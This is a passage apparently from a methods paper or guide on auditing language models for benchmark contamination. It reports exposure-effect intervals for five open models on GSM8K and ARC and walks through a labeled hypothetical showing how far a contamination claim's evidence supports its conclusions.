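Opoku and Banahene's main analysis used a radius of 2 percentage points. For OLMo-2-7B on GSM8K, the public-form gap was between about −3.6 and 6.6 points, and the control gap was between −7.6 and 11.0. The effect of exposure is therefore between −3.6 − 11.0 − 2 = −16.6 and 6.6 + 7.6 + 2 = 16.2 points. Each starting interval has 97.5% confidence, so the final interval has about 95%.

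They tested five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC, with control banks of 60 and 40 questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with approximate 95% margins.

| Model | GSM8K, public-form gap | GSM8K, control gap | ARC, public-form gap | ARC, control gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 ± 4.5 | 1.7 ± 8.1 | 1.8 ± 4.0 | 1.3 ± 10.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.5 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 11.9 | 1.5 ± 19.2 | −8.8 ± 11.0 |
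| Phi-3-mini | 1.8 ± 3.5 | 0.8 ± 4.9 | −0.3 ± 19.2 | 0.0 ± 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 9.3 | −0.8 ± 2.9 | 2.5 ± 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 ± 4.7 | −1.7 ± 5.2 | 3.3 ± 3.6 | 2.5 ± 8.6 |

The two margins of 19.2 come from a more cautious formula, which Opoku and Banahene used when fewer than 30 questions showed any gap. None of the ten public-form gaps was clearly different from zero, nor were the estimated effects of exposure.

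These results rule out less than they seem to. Opoku and Banahene would report an advantage only if both the public-form gap and the estimated effect of exposure were clearly different from zero. In their simulations, this rule detected a 10-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. The public-form gap alone detected it in at least 95% of simulated audits, but could not separate the effect of exposure from the ordinary effect of rewording. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 controls, the full rule detected the advantage more often, 58% of the time on GSM8K and 87% on ARC.

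Most of the uncertainty comes from the small control banks, and ignoring it can make a chance difference look like contamination. On ARC, SmolLM2 did 8.8 points worse on the controls' first versions than on their rewordings, a difference that could easily be chance. If the auditor treated −8.8 as exact, the estimated effect of exposure would be between 5 and 15 points, which looks like a clear finding of contamination.

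The auditor must use judgement to choose the radius, and one that is too small makes the interval misleading. In a simulation where the ordinary effect differed by 5 points, the intervals contained the true effect of exposure 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero and 93.1% of the time with a radius of 2.5 points. An auditor should show the result for several radii, as Opoku and Banahene did for values from 0 to 10 points.

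A narrow interval around zero means that the published wording gives the model no advantage larger than the interval's upper end. The model could still be contaminated, because much of what a model gains from leaked questions can carry over to rewordings.

### How to read a claim of contamination

Suppose a paper claims that its detector found GPT-style model X to be contaminated on benchmark Y. The detector gives the model the first 60% of each question and flags the question if the model completes it exactly. It flags 90 of Y's 500 questions. The table lists what a reader should ask, in order, with invented answers and the strongest statement the evidence supports at each stage.

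| Question | Answer in the paper | Strongest statement so far |
|---|---|---|
| What did the detector observe? | Exact completions of 90 questions | X completed 18% of Y's questions word for word |
| Did the authors fix the settings first and report every test? | Yes, for all 20 model–benchmark pairs | The 18% is not the best of many unreported attempts |
| Where did the detector work on labeled cases? | On a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, where it caught 70% of seen items and flagged 1% of unseen ones | The detector can find recent, heavy exposure in that model |
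| How often does it flag unseen questions on X? | 4 of 200 new questions | X completes Y's questions more often than new ones, by 12 to 20 percentage points |
| Could the questions differ in some other way? | The endings are equally long, a text-only classifier is near chance, and other model families complete only 25 of the 90 | X was very probably trained on some of Y's questions or close variants |
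| Where did X's developer get the text? | Unknown | No stronger statement, and no basis for saying that the developer used Y's own file or did so deliberately |
| Did exposure raise X's score? | Not measured | No statement about the score |

If the paper had no unseen controls, the reader could go no further than the third row. If the text-only classifier had easily separated Y's questions from the new ones, the reader could go no further than the fourth row, because the difference might come from the questions themselves.

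The paper also cannot report what share of Y the model saw, because nobody knows the detector's true positive rate on X. If the detector catches 70% of seen questions on X, as it did on the fine-tuned model, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives a share of (0.18 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 24%. If it catches only 20%, the share is 0.16 / 0.18, or about 89%. The 410 questions that the detector did not flag therefore have no label.

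A negative result needs the same care. Suppose the detector had flagged 10 of Y's 500 questions, or 2%, the same rate as for the new questions. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2.3 to 2.3 percentage points. If the detector catches 70% of seen questions on X, then X has seen at most about 3% of Y. If it catches only 5%, X could have seen more than three-quarters of Y. Researchers could report that the detector flagged Y's questions no more often than new ones and that they do not know how much exposure it would miss on X, but they could not report that X is clean.
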